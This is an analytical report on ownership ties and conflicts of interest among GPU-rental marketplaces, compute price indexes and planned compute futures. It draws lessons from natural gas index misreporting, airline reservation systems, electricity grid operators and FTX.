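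One remedy is to give the checks to someone who earns the same fee whether the customer passes or fails. BIS already has a similar rule for hardware, issued in January 2026. According to Policy Risk, it bars the laboratory that tests chips bound for China from having a financial stake in the companies involved. A separate checker could keep the ownership records to itself and tell a marketplace only whether a customer had passed and how much compute the customer could rent. It wouldn't need to know prices, and the index provider could do its work without customers' names. NAIRR's coordinator can share out donated servers without knowing private contract terms or futures positions.

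Even a well-designed checker would be neutral only between buyers and sellers, because it would have to enforce the policy of the government it answers to. The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Cloud companies in those countries may not want to send their customer lists to a US coordinator that applies such a rule. If each country sets up its own coordinator, a customer could again avoid notice by splitting its order across borders.

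## Who owns the intermediaries, and where do their interests conflict?

Several of the firms that match buyers with GPUs, publish reference prices or plan to list futures have owners or managers in common, and others depend on each other for business. These ties can create a conflict of interest by giving a firm, or its owners, a stake in the prices it helps to set. As of early December 2026, however, there is no public evidence that any of the firms below has abused its position in the compute market.

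| Tie | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRW and Jump, two trading firms, invest in Silicon Data | March 2025 | Both invested again in August 2026 |
| Carmen Li heads both Silicon Data and Compute Exchange | Since October 2025 | No reported change |
| Nvidia invests in a GPU-leasing fund that the investment firm Valor manages | Public since January 2026 | No reported change |
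| CME plans futures on Silicon Data's indexes | Public since May 2026 | Waiting for the CFTC |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) plans futures on Ornn's index | Public since May 2026 | Not yet trading |
| Architect buys a licensed US exchange | May 2026 | Compute futures not yet trading |
| Architect and Compute Desk plan to link futures to GPU delivery | July 2026 | Not yet running |
| CME and a Valor-linked fund invest in Silicon Data | August 2026 | Size of stakes not public |

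### Silicon Data and Compute Exchange

Don Wilson founded and still runs DRW, a Chicago trading firm. In March 2025, DRW and Jump led a $4.7 million funding round for Silicon Data. The other investors included Woodside AI and the venture arm of a third trading firm, Wintermute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data raises $4.7M for AI-driven GPU market insights* (2025).

SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that Woodside's chief executive, Suna Said, co-founded Compute Exchange with Wilson. Kutler names Li as a third co-founder. Simeon Bochev, the marketplace's previous chief executive, said in AI Street's *AI’s Biggest Cost Lacks Standard Pricing* that he started it with Wilson in April 2024, after they met at a dinner Wilson hosted for the heads of most of the neoclouds. Bochev then worked for one of them, Lambda.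 Wilson is a co-founder in all three accounts, and his firm also has a stake in Silicon Data.

Silicon Data and Compute Exchange worked together under separate chief executives until October 2025, but Li now runs both, so older descriptions of them as partners are out of date. Wilson calls them sister companies. They are easy to confuse, and Kutler's article at one point describes Silicon Data as operating a GPU marketplace, which is Compute Exchange's business.

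In August 2026 Silicon Data raised another $30.5 million. It said DRW, Jump and Wintermute had invested again and CME had joined them. In that announcement, Li described benchmarks as "independent referees". That description is awkward because three of Silicon Data's shareholders are trading firms and a fourth, CME, plans to run the futures market. On the same day, CME Group (2026) announced an October launch date for its futures. It described Silicon Data as "backed by global trading firm DRW" but didn't mention its own investment.

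A shareholder with 1% may have no influence, while one with a board seat could affect budgets, hiring and perhaps methods. Outsiders can see that a conflict exists, but they can't judge how strong it is without knowing the size of the stakes and the names of the directors.

The Valor Atreides AI Fund led the August round. Valor also manages a separate fund that owns GPUs. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center* (2026) describes how that fund bought $5.4 billion of data-center equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, to lease to a subsidiary of the AI company xAI.

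This matters because Silicon Data also estimates what used servers are worth. Li said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that the company had started working with credit rating agencies. A 1% change in the estimated value of Valor's equipment would amount to $54 million, more than the $35.2 million Silicon Data raised in its two funding rounds. Nothing suggests that Silicon Data has valued this equipment, or that Valor has asked for favourable numbers. But a lender that relied on Silicon Data's valuations would want to know about its tie to Valor.

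### Ornn, ICE and Architect

Ornn combines an index with a venue for trading compute, as Li's two companies do together. Its funding came mainly from venture capital firms. Kutler reports that Crucible Ventures and Vine Ventures led a $5.7 million round in October 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz led a $33 million round in June 2026. He doesn't name ICE among the investors, so its only known tie to Ornn is commercial.

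Venture firms may have conflicts of interest too. Andreessen Horowitz also backs AI companies that buy a lot of compute and would benefit from lower prices, while Valor's leasing fund would benefit from higher prices.

In July 2026, ICE also announced plans for futures on a second index, from the compute exchange NATIVX. If Ornn's data proved unreliable, ICE would have less to lose by saying so than an exchange with only one supplier and a stake in that supplier.

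Ornn's index and its trading venue can affect each other even if everyone acts honestly. Suppose the index covers 500,000 GPU-hours at a volume-weighted average of $2.40. The venue then cuts its fees to attract a large neocloud, which sells 100,000 hours there at $2.10. If the index counts those trades, it falls to $2.35. That lowers the settlement price of futures, so everyone who sold them gains five cents per GPU-hour.

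Ornn's public response to concerns about manipulation is mainly about regulation. Lai (2026) reports in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* that Ornn asked the CFTC to apply existing law through broad principles, while keeping the established protections against manipulation and distorted settlement prices. Neither this request nor Ornn's use of recorded trades separates the people who run the venue from the people who calculate the index.

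In May 2026, Architect bought IMX Health, a derivatives exchange already licensed by the CFTC, and it plans to reopen it as the American Innovation Exchange. It's less clear whose index its US futures will use. According to Kutler, Architect partnered with Ornn, while Markets Media reports a collaboration with Compute Desk on the new exchange, followed in July by their delivery network, ComputeConnect.

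If Architect uses Compute Desk's index, Compute Desk would both publish the settlement price and grade the clusters that traders receive under their futures contracts. If it graded a cluster one step too high, and that step was worth 15 cents per GPU-hour, a trader taking 100 GPUs for a month would overpay by $10,950. Compute Desk would have a reason to grade generously if strict grading drove suppliers away from its trading venue.

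Brett Harrison, Architect's chief executive, argues that a small, dedicated company can serve real users of compute better than a large exchange, which also has to please hedge funds and retail traders. He also says only a specialist can keep up with new chips. Both points are plausible, but a specialist has more to lose if its main product fails. CME could drop an unreliable compute contract and still have its oil and interest-rate business.

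### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that neoclouds rent out, and it also helps some of its customers pay for them. tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* reports that Nvidia was an anchor investor in Valor's leasing fund, which bought Nvidia chips. This investment links Nvidia indirectly to the manager behind Silicon Data's lead investor, but Nvidia has no known stake in Silicon Data.

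Nvidia has a more direct interest in rental prices through CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia, already a shareholder, had agreed to buy capacity through April 2032 that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers. The initial order was worth $6.3 billion. If demand for GPUs falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and may also have to rent back some it has already sold.

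High GPU rents help Nvidia because they make new GPUs look profitable to buyers and safe to lenders. Nvidia controls so much of the supply that it can also influence those rents by deciding who gets new chips, and when. Its Compute MatchMake service, which introduces customers to cloud suppliers, creates another conflict. If Nvidia sent customers first to neoclouds it had invested in, other suppliers could lose business even if they offered better prices. There is no public evidence that it does this.

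In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and three other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Nvidia describes the financing platforms as independent and funded by third parties. That would let outside investors decide what to fund, though Nvidia would still profit from the chips they paid for. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that these chips are good investments because software updates keep improving them and owners can move them to other uses. He may be right, but given Nvidia's interest in selling chips, lenders would be wise to get an independent assessment.

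### Trading on an affiliate's index

Wilson has predicted that compute will become the world's largest commodity. If DRW trades CME's futures, it will hold contracts that settle on an index from a company it partly owns. The crudest risk is that an owner asks the index provider to change the index value. That would be dangerous for both, because it would probably be illegal and leave written evidence.

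Knowing the method is a subtler advantage, since Silicon Data doesn't appear to publish its list of neoclouds or their weights. A trader who knew that one neocloud had 15% of the weight, and saw it raise its price by 40 cents, could work out that the index would rise by about six cents and buy futures before others did. On 1,000 contracts, that would be worth $43,800. The other traders would lose money only because they didn't know the weights, even though nobody had distorted the index.

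DRW can't have profited in this way from CME's futures, which haven't started trading. Wilson argued in August that the CFTC was wrong to delay the futures with a long comment period. The delay does leave neoclouds and AI companies without a hedge, but it also costs Wilson's businesses money, so there is reason to discount his view as one would any owner's.

Wilson, quoted by Kutler, defends the index as "robust, well-constructed and not readily susceptible to manipulation". He says it uses data from many neoclouds and from Compute Exchange, and doesn't rely on a few hyperscalers. This addresses the risk that a single supplier could move the price, but leaves open what DRW may learn from Silicon Data and whether shareholders have a say when the method changes.

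His reference to Compute Exchange also raises the question of whether its prices affect the two indexes CME has chosen. CME's contracts are supposed to track on-demand prices, but Compute Exchange mainly sells reserved and forward capacity. Silicon Data may convert those prices to on-demand equivalents, use them only as a check, or leave them out. If they do affect the indexes, a marketplace that Wilson co-founded would be supplying data for contracts that DRW could trade.

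The CFTC has observed that some of the trades behind published prices take place on venues that a few participants operate or dominate, according to *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, a client alert from the law firm Willkie (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026).

Competition among DRW, Jump and Wintermute may discourage Silicon Data from favoring one of them. If it gave one firm early access to its data, the other two would have the motive and expertise to object. They would have much less reason to object if all three got early access, and a neocloud with no stake in Silicon Data would then be the only party trading without it.

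### Seeing customers' orders

Compute Exchange connects to suppliers' inventory systems. "We know who has what," Li told theCUBE. The exchange also receives buyers' requests before most of the market knows about them. Because posted rates can stay flat while GPUs sell out, this information could reveal a price rise before the index does.

Suppose a buyer asks for 4,000 B200s when the marketplace can see that most suppliers are nearly full. An affiliate that learned of the request could buy 1,000 B200 futures. If the reference price then rose by ten cents, the affiliate would gain $73,000. The seller of those futures might be a neocloud that has never used Compute Exchange and could not know why it lost. Suppliers might also see the futures price rise and raise their quotes to the original buyer.

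Compute Exchange's main safeguard is that it owns no GPUs and takes no positions, so it has no cluster of its own to promote and can't trade against its customers. Li compared it to the New York Stock Exchange, which doesn't own the stocks it lists. Bochev also said that Compute Exchange didn't publicly name the companies behind a deal. These safeguards apply to the marketplace, but the concern here is its affiliates. Neither Compute Exchange nor Silicon Data appears to have published rules on what they may tell each other, or what either may tell DRW.

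Silicon Data's advisory work creates a similar risk. Li told theCUBE that she was helping "probably a dozen" market participants set up desks to trade compute, including banks that want to help neoclouds and AI companies hedge. Her knowledge of the market makes her advice valuable, but some of that knowledge may come from customers who don't expect the marketplace to share their plans. Silicon Data also has a reason to hesitate before changing a method that its advisory clients have built their trades on.

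### How commissions can steer a buyer

A broker can have a conflict of interest even if it owns nothing and does no trading. If two suppliers offer equally good clusters and each pays the broker a percentage of its price, the broker can earn more by recommending the more expensive one.

| Per GPU-hour | Supplier A | Supplier B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the buyer | $2.00 | $2.10 | 10 cents |
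| Commission rate | 2% | 6% | 4 percentage points |
| Broker's commission | 4.0 cents | 12.6 cents | 8.6 cents |
| Amount the supplier keeps | $1.96 | $1.974 | 1.4 cents |

If the broker steers the buyer to B, the buyer pays 10 cents more per GPU-hour, of which the broker gets 8.6 cents and the supplier 1.4 cents. For a startup that rents 512 GPUs for six months, this adds about $224,000 to the bill, of which about $193,000 goes to the broker.

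Nearly all the harm comes from the gap between the commission rates. If both suppliers paid 2%, the broker would gain only 0.2 cents by recommending B, and the risk of losing a repeat customer would probably outweigh that gain. A flat fee of four cents from either supplier would remove even that small incentive.

Different rates can also raise prices for buyers whose brokers recommend A. If A loses too many deals, it may decide to pay 6% as well. The suppliers would then be competing more for the broker's recommendation than for the buyer's money. To keep netting $1.96, A would have to raise its price from $2.00 to about $2.09.

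A broker who recommends B may have a good reason, such as a faster network or a better repair record. But without seeing both commission rates, the buyer can't tell whether the broker chose B for that reason or for the 6% commission. Bochev described startup founders who bought GPU time through a trusted adviser's own company and paid 30% to 40% above the market price. He didn't name anyone, and he was selling an alternative to such deals, so the case shows how steering can happen but not how common it is.

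Li told theCUBE that she doesn't care which supplier a buyer picks, because Compute Exchange earns its fee either way. That would be a strong safeguard if every supplier paid the same amount per GPU-hour. Bochev called the fee "fixed", but the rate isn't public. If the fee is a percentage of the price, Compute Exchange earns more from expensive offers, and if large suppliers have negotiated discounts, it earns more from small ones.

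SF Compute can also charge sellers different rates, but its order book follows fixed matching rules, so it can't simply recommend the seller that pays it the most.

### Favouring one's own capacity

An operator with its own GPUs usually has more to gain from steering buyers than a broker does. Suppose a marketplace earns a 10% fee, or 20 cents, when a buyer rents from an outside supplier at $2.00 per GPU-hour. It also has an idle cluster that it could rent out at $2.10, with power and other running costs of 50 cents. Renting out its own cluster would earn it $1.60 towards the cost of the chips, eight times the fee. The buyer would pay only 10 cents more, which a small difference in the order of search results could easily hide.

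SF Compute manages clusters for investors and trades on its own order book, while Fluence runs auctions alongside its own GPU cloud. Both therefore have an incentive to favor their own capacity over competitors', though neither is known to have acted on it. SF Compute protects customers mainly by applying the same matching rules to their orders as to its own, but this helps only once a cluster is on the order book. The company also decides which outside clusters pass its tests, and a long delay in approving a competitor's machines would keep its own fully booked.

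Owning capacity has benefits too. A marketplace with its own cluster can serve customers before outside suppliers join, and may be able to replace a broken node quickly. Compute Exchange, which owns no capacity, has had to leave most of the requested volume unfilled. A buyer who urgently needs GPUs may prefer a marketplace that owns some, despite its conflict of interest.

### Licensing an index to an exchange that profits from volume

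A derivatives exchange charges both the buyer and the seller. CME Group plans to charge a total of $11.00 when two non-members trade one contract on its electronic platform, plus $2.70 if both hold it until it settles in cash. If they arrange the trade privately, the trading fees rise to $14.60. These amounts are the same whether an H100 rents for $2 or $4, so the fees give CME no reason to prefer a high or low price.

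Trading fees give CME a reason to keep the contract trading. At 5,000 contracts a day, a week's halt to fix a faulty index would cost CME $275,000 in fees. CME's investment in Silicon Data adds to this incentive, because its stake would gain value if Silicon Data's index became the industry standard and would probably lose value if CME switched to Ornn's. If CME put off a halt for these reasons, hedgers would be harmed because their contracts would continue to settle on a flawed price.

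Silicon Data also has a financial interest in the futures continuing to trade. The terms of its licence to CME aren't public, but even a flat annual fee would depend on that. If it were paid per contract, it would lose income whenever it declared its data too thin to publish. Ornn would face the same problem with ICE, and Compute Desk with Nodal.

Concern for its reputation gives CME an opposing incentive, because a scandal over an index could end the contract and damage the exchange's other products. This makes CME a more cautious owner than a startup might be. CME may also have learned more about Silicon Data's methods while deciding whether to invest than it would have through a licence alone. That benefits hedgers only if CME is willing to act on what it learned.

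Kalshi has a version of this conflict without an outside index provider. In July 2026 it began publishing forward price curves, which show expected prices at future dates, for three Nvidia chips. Kutler reports that Kalshi promotes the curves as a reference price for private deals and offers its own exchange to anyone who wants to lock in a price. Publishing the curves therefore promotes the exchange. If few people trade there, the curves could look more certain than they are.

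The exchanges also have access to their regulator through the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee, whose members include the chief executives of CME and ICE. Compute futures came up at the committee's first meeting in August 2026. The committee only gives advice, and regulators need to hear from exchanges, but a startup that would trade the contracts has no comparable access.

### The case for trading firms as owners

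Wilson mainly argues that hedging makes data centers cheaper to build. A lender that can protect itself against falling rents should accept a lower interest rate, and on a $1 billion loan, a rate one percentage point lower saves $10 million a year. But a hedge needs a counterparty, and when a neocloud wants to sell futures in March, there may be no AI company that wants to buy until June. A trading firm can buy from the neocloud in March and sell to the AI company in June.

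This service could be worth more to a hedger than a perfectly neutral index. In a thin market, for example, traders might buy at $2.35 and sell at $2.45. A neocloud that sells 100 contracts would give up five cents per GPU-hour compared with the midpoint, or $3,650 in total. If a market maker buys at $2.39 and sells at $2.41, the cost falls to $730. The neocloud is better off as long as it loses less than four cents per GPU-hour from the market maker's ties to the index.

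Trading firms can also bring money and expertise before an index earns anything. Silicon Data says it spent two years building the price history that a futures market needed. Traders know how others might try to distort a settlement price, so they can help an index provider prepare.

However, none of this requires a trading firm to own part of the index provider. DRW could quote prices in CME's futures without owning shares in Silicon Data, and it could advise on the method in public, where its competitors would see the advice. The funding argument is stronger for early 2025, when few investors may have been interested in GPU prices. But only seven months later, Ornn raised slightly more than Silicon Data had in its seed round, from a group led by venture firms. By August 2026 Silicon Data had investors such as Samsung and the fund manager VanEck, so it could probably have funded its next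 stage without selling more shares to firms that may trade on its index.

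## What do earlier markets show about neutral operators?

Compute indexes and marketplaces are too new to show whether ownership ties like DRW's and CME's lead to harm, but older markets have longer records. US natural gas traders reported prices to index publishers while holding contracts that depended on those prices. Airlines ran the booking systems that ranked their rivals' flights. Electricity regulators promoted grid operators that own no power plants. The crypto exchange FTX secretly gave its owner's trading firm special privileges. Most of these cases are well documented because something went wrong, so they show how intermediaries can fail but not how often.

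### False trades in the natural gas indexes

Around 2000, the most influential price indexes for US natural gas came from two trade publications, *Gas Daily* and *Inside FERC*. They averaged the trades that companies chose to report, and outsiders could not verify the results. Many of these companies held contracts whose value depended on the published prices. Some also sold electricity in California, where power prices were based partly on gas prices.

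After California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas and electricity sales, told its staff to investigate. Their report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, concluded that false reporting had become "epidemic". Five large traders (Williams, Dynegy, AEP, CMS and El Paso Merchant Energy) admitted that employees had falsified reports. Traders invented deals, inflated volumes, left deals out and changed prices. They mostly wanted to increase the value of their own positions, or to make a market look busier so that others would join it. Many did this openly, and some believed that the publishers could spot and remove fictional trades, which FERC's staff could not confirm.

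A false report is also cheaper than a manipulative trade. In the earlier compute example, a trader spent an extra $12,000 on overpriced GPU-hours to gain $17,520 on futures. If the index provider had accepted the trader's reported price without checking it, the trader could have made the same gain without spending the $12,000.

FERC's staff named supply shortages and a badly designed electricity market as the root causes of the crisis, rather than blaming it entirely on false reports. It couldn't work out how much of the rise in gas prices came from real scarcity. It also found that one company, Reliant, had moved prices with genuine trades. At Topock, a trading point for gas entering California, Reliant bought and sold many times what it needed in quick bursts, which broke no explicit rule. The staff estimated that without this trading, gas would have cost $8.54 less per million British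 thermal units in December 2000.

Penalties for false reporting accumulated over several years. In January 2004 six firms settled for a total of $50 million, including $26.5 million from Aquila's trading arm and $16 million from e prime, according to the CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Imposes a Total of $50 Million* (2004). GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted $305 million in CFTC fines from 2001 to 2005 for attempted manipulation of gas prices, mostly in cases about false reports. The CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Continues its Aggressive Enforcement Program* (2007) gives a slightly higher total of $308 million since December 2002. It includes other kinds of energy case and covers charges against 38 companies and 25 individuals. Many fines appear in both totals.

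GAO also found that many of the cases began with information that did not come from surveillance by the CFTC or the futures exchange, because the false reports were unrelated to trading on the exchange. A regulator that watched only compute futures could similarly miss false reports about GPU rentals.

In July 2003, FERC published standards for companies that report trades and for publishers of price indexes (summarized in FERC 2022). Reporting remained voluntary, but companies that reported were supposed to have a department independent of their traders do the reporting, and to include every relevant deal with unaffiliated companies. In return, FERC would presume that they had acted in good faith. Publishers that wanted FERC's approval had to compare reported purchases with reported sales, publish the number and volume of trades behind each price, and have an independent audit every year.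 In a joint statement with FERC, the CFTC (2003) promised not to bring false-reporting cases over honest mistakes.

Reporting increased at first, but the volume companies reported fell by about 58% between 2010 and 2020. Cornerstone Research's *Characteristics of U.S. Natural Gas Transactions* (2025) documents the decline in reporting since 2008. In a "fixed-price" deal, the buyer and seller agree on a price themselves, without referring to an index.

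| Measure | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible fixed-price volume traded by companies that report | 62% | 29% |
| Number of the 20 largest companies that report | 14 | 7 |
| Share of all volume priced from an index | 67% | 85% |
| Index-priced volume per unit of volume potentially reported | 3.6 | 21.3 |

The indexes use somewhat more data than the table suggests, because the publisher S&P Global Platts has added anonymous trades from ICE's platform since 2017. Even so, a growing share of the market relies on prices that fewer companies help to set.

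Greg Leonard of Cornerstone Research calls the shift to index pricing "a vote of confidence by entities with money at stake". But companies could also be free-riding on others' reports, since using the index gives them a market price without revealing their own deals or risking a penalty for a reporting mistake. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen argues in *Proposals to Improve Natural Gas Price Transparency* that voluntary reporting leaves prices open to manipulation. He wants FERC to run a free public system that covers all transactions. FERC made more modest changes in 2022. It let companies report only their next-day or only their next-month trades, to reduce the work, and asked publishers to renew their approval every seven years.

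The standards may have made the remaining reports more honest, but the effect is hard to measure. GAO concluded in 2007 that the CFTC could not show whether its enforcement program met its overall objectives.

Much of the gas remedy could work for compute indexes that rely on surveys or reported trades. A neocloud's finance department, rather than its futures traders, could report its contracts, and the index provider could publish the number of trades behind each price. Checking the buyer's report against the seller's would achieve less than it does for gas. Gas at a given trading point is much the same whoever sells it, but two companies can truthfully report a rental at $2.00 per GPU-hour and leave out the slow network that made it cheap. FERC also had an incentive to offer publishers, because pipelines and utilities can more easily use an approved index in their regulated rates. Compute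 index providers would lack that incentive because neoclouds don't need a regulator's approval for their prices.

A similar fall in reporting would make it easier to profit from manipulating a compute index. In the earlier example of an index based on 500,000 GPU-hours, a trader needed at least 685 futures contracts to profit from overpaying. If the reported volume fell by 58%, 288 contracts would be enough.

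### Airlines that ranked their rivals' flights

In the early 1980s, many US travel agents booked flights through computer reservation systems. United Airlines owned Apollo and American Airlines owned Sabre, the two largest systems. An agent's screen showed only eight flights at a time, so a flight on the second screen could lose a sale even if it suited the traveler better.

Before 1984 these systems listed their owners' flights first, according to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986). An owner could do this without an obvious rule such as "United first". Suppose a system scores each flight by the number of minutes between its departure and the time the traveler requested, adds 60 to every rival's score, and lists the lowest scores first. A rival's flight 10 minutes from the requested time would score 70 and appear below the owner's flight 50 minutes away, which would score 50. The list would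 look plausible, so the travel agent would have little reason to question it. Each lost booking was small, but biased displays apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra revenue.

Rival airlines also complained that the systems made monopoly profits. United and American replied that their returns matched those on similarly risky investments and rewarded their innovation, according to GAO's *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*. Wilson makes a similar argument for trading firms that invest in compute indexes. The airlines may well have deserved a good return for building systems the whole industry needed, but they could have earned it from booking fees without hiding their rivals' flights.

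The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned biased displays in 1984, and a federal appeals court upheld its rules the next year. Airlines that owned one system also had to take part in the others, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

The ban seems to have worked better than the other rules. Looking back over about twenty years, the Department of Justice found that the rules against bias appeared to have achieved their goals without significant enforcement problems or harmful side effects, but that the rules on compulsory participation and travel agent contracts had not reduced the systems' power over airlines. One likely reason is that a biased display is easier to detect than an excessive fee. A rival airline could search for a route and see where its flights appeared, but it couldn't tell from a search what a fair booking fee would be.

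The ban didn't remove every advantage of ownership. Apollo and Sabre still had 71% of the market in 1988, and GAO reported that owners could also benefit in less visible ways. Agents might find an owner's flights easier and more reliable to book because its internal booking system shared hardware and software with the reservation system. A Federal Register notice (1997) addressed a dispute over how Apollo displayed single-plane flights. Critics argued that Galileo, which operated Apollo, had made a change that favored its main owners, including United.

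The Transportation Department decided in 2004 to end the rules but kept its power to act against anticompetitive conduct (Federal Register, 2004). By then, airlines had sold their stakes in the systems. The Department of Justice had based its advice on these sales being permanent, and it wanted close scrutiny of any airline that tried to buy back in.

A marketplace that lists its own clusters alongside other suppliers' has the same incentive to favor its own offers that United and American had. The same remedy could apply. The operator could publish its ranking formula and use it for every offer, and suppliers could run test searches to check that it does. However, a fair formula is harder to write for clusters than for flights, because a faster network or a better repair record may justify a higher rank. Bias can also enter before the ranking, if some providers never receive the buyer's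 request. A travel agent could press a button to see the next eight flights, but a Compute Exchange buyer can't see offers from providers that were never asked.

Compute suppliers have more alternatives than airlines had. No compute marketplace is known to have a market share close to Apollo's or Sabre's, and a neocloud that distrusts one marketplace can use another or sell directly to customers.

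### Who controls an independent grid operator?

A utility that owns both power plants and transmission lines can favor its own plants by making it hard for competitors to use the lines. In the late 1990s, FERC encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent system operators, also called regional transmission organizations. Seth Blumsack's *Measuring the Benefits and Costs of Regional Electric Grid Integration* describes such an operator as a non-profit that owns no assets and takes no position in the power market. It manages the lines its members own and often runs the market that decides which plants produce electricity.

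To win approval, these organizations had to show that the industry did not control their governance, according to *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate's Control* (2024). FERC believed that independence would make companies confident of fair treatment and attract investment.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022), which compares hourly data on demand, output and generators' costs across regions that adopted markets at different times between 1999 and 2012. Markets reduced production costs by 5%. Trade between service areas rose by 25%, the gains from that trade rose by 55%, and the cost of running uneconomical plants fell by 16%. These are effects of the switch to markets as a whole, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the operators' independence. Utilities may have traded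 more because they trusted the operator, because the market made cheaper plants easier to find, or both.

A grid operator that owns no power plants can still be influenced by its members. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, has an independent board, but many changes to its market rules need the support of a committee of its members. Only members have the right to propose changes to the agreement that governs how they elect the board.

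*Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network* (Blumsack, 2026) explains how the committee votes. Each member belongs to one of five sectors: generation owners, transmission owners, other suppliers, electric distributors and end-use customers. PJM calculates the share of "yes" votes in each sector, from 0 to 1, and adds the five shares. A proposal passes if the total is above 3.335.

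The sectors have equal weight but very different sizes, and "other suppliers" make up about two-thirds of the voting members. The table uses an assumed membership of 300, with 200 in that sector and 25 in each of the others.

| Votes in favor | Members in favor | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other suppliers, generation owners and transmission owners | 250 (83%) | 3.0 | Fails |
| The same members, plus 5 distributors and 5 end-use customers | 260 (87%) | 3.4 | Passes |
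| Everyone except other suppliers | 100 (33%) | 4.0 | Passes |

Any two sectors can therefore block a proposal if all their members vote against it. Blumsack reports that this has happened repeatedly. Generation and transmission owners have blocked changes that might have lowered the price customers pay to have enough power plants available, known as the cost of capacity, while distributors and end-use customers have blocked changes that might have raised it.

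Some critics say grid operators protect established companies. *Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era* calls the operators "private membership clubs" in which incumbents make the rules and can oppose new clean-energy technologies. *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate's Control* argues that largely the same companies have held power since the operators began. By contrast, Blumsack concludes from studies of PJM's votes that no group consistently wins in the members' committee, and that the larger problem is a "culture of 'no'".

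Both views could be right. If the existing rules suit a company, it benefits whenever the committee fails to agree. Companies with many affiliates may also have more influence over proposals, because each affiliate can vote in the lower committees that prepare them. Transmission owners have more than three times as many affiliates as voting members.

This deadlock may do fairly little harm. Blumsack (2020) attributed about 2% to 4% of PJM's excess capacity to the way its members set the rules. But slow decisions could do more harm when the industry is changing quickly. *The Evolution of Participatory Policy Making for Regional Power Grids* (2025), based on interviews with PJM's managers, staff and members, found that growing tensions had made some issues increasingly hard to resolve.

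In his comments for a FERC conference in July 2026, Blumsack recommended making members' votes advisory or abolishing them, and giving state governments a role in choosing the board. Such reforms are hard to pass because many need the support of the members who would lose power. Transmission owners can also threaten to leave PJM if they dislike a new rule.

A compute marketplace can likewise separate its operator from the suppliers that own the GPUs, as Compute Exchange does, but someone still has to write the rules. Suppose neoclouds, lenders, AI companies, traders and brokers voted as five sectors under PJM's system on how many H100-hours equal one B200-hour. Neoclouds with many old chips and the lenders that financed them could together block a ratio that made an H100 worth less, which would keep the old ratio in use even as the chips' rental values changed.

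The argument for a single grid operator doesn't carry over to compute. Power plants in a region share the same lines, and supply must match demand at every moment, so conflicting instructions from two operators could cause a blackout. A startup can rent some GPUs through SF Compute and others through a broker without disrupting anyone else's work. Buyers and suppliers can also leave a compute venue much more easily than a utility can leave PJM. This protects them from an unfair operator, but it also means a fair operator could lose them by enforcing strict rules.

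### FTX and its owner's trading firm

FTX was a crypto derivatives exchange that opened in 2019. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, held a majority of its shares and 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that made markets on FTX. The main official account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). FTX and Alameda agreed to its findings when they settled with the CFTC.

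FTX promoted software that automatically closed a trader's positions when losses grew too large. A setting called "Allow Negative" exempted Alameda from this and let it withdraw assets even when its balance was below zero. Alameda could also borrow up to $65 billion. At first, FTX had no bank accounts of its own for customers' deposits, so it told customers to wire their money to accounts Alameda controlled. In the earlier clearing example, a neocloud that stopped paying lost its $29,200 deposit and its position. A neocloud with Alameda's privileges could have kept the position and withdrawn other traders' deposits.

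Alameda used customers' money to trade, invest and repay loans, and by mid-2022 it owed FTX about $8 billion. FTX executives hid the debt by moving it to an account with no obvious link to Alameda. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their assets after the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. FTX couldn't pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

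FTX seemed to have safeguards against this. Its terms of service prohibited it from lending customers' digital assets, and Bankman-Fried told a Senate committee in February 2022 that it kept customers' assets separate from its own. He had also stepped down as Alameda's chief executive in August 2021 and appointed two successors. But he kept direct authority over all its major trading and investment decisions, so the change did little to separate the two firms.

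The court ordered FTX and Alameda to pay $8.7 billion in restitution and give up $4 billion in gains. The CFTC (2024) said the combined $12.7 billion would compensate customers and other victims. Payments to customers and lenders in the bankruptcy count towards this total, so much of it was not extra money. Finextra's *CFTC orders FTX to pay customers $12.7 billion* reports that Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence in March 2024. The CFTC also sued FTX engineer Nishad Singh for allegedly helping to build or maintain Alameda's privileges, and later settled with him, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit*.

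These penalties don't show which rules would have prevented the fraud. FTX's main company never registered with the CFTC, so the case doesn't show how well the rules for US exchanges work either.

A compute venue that holds customers' money and trades on its own platform could give itself similar privileges. SF Compute does both, although there is no sign that it has given itself any. The sample code it has published can't rule out a hidden exemption, because Alameda's exemption was a setting on its account. An auditor would have to inspect account settings and bank balances. Index providers pose a different danger because they don't hold traders' deposits. DRW's stake in Silicon Data could give DRW useful information, but wouldn't let it withdraw other traders' margin.

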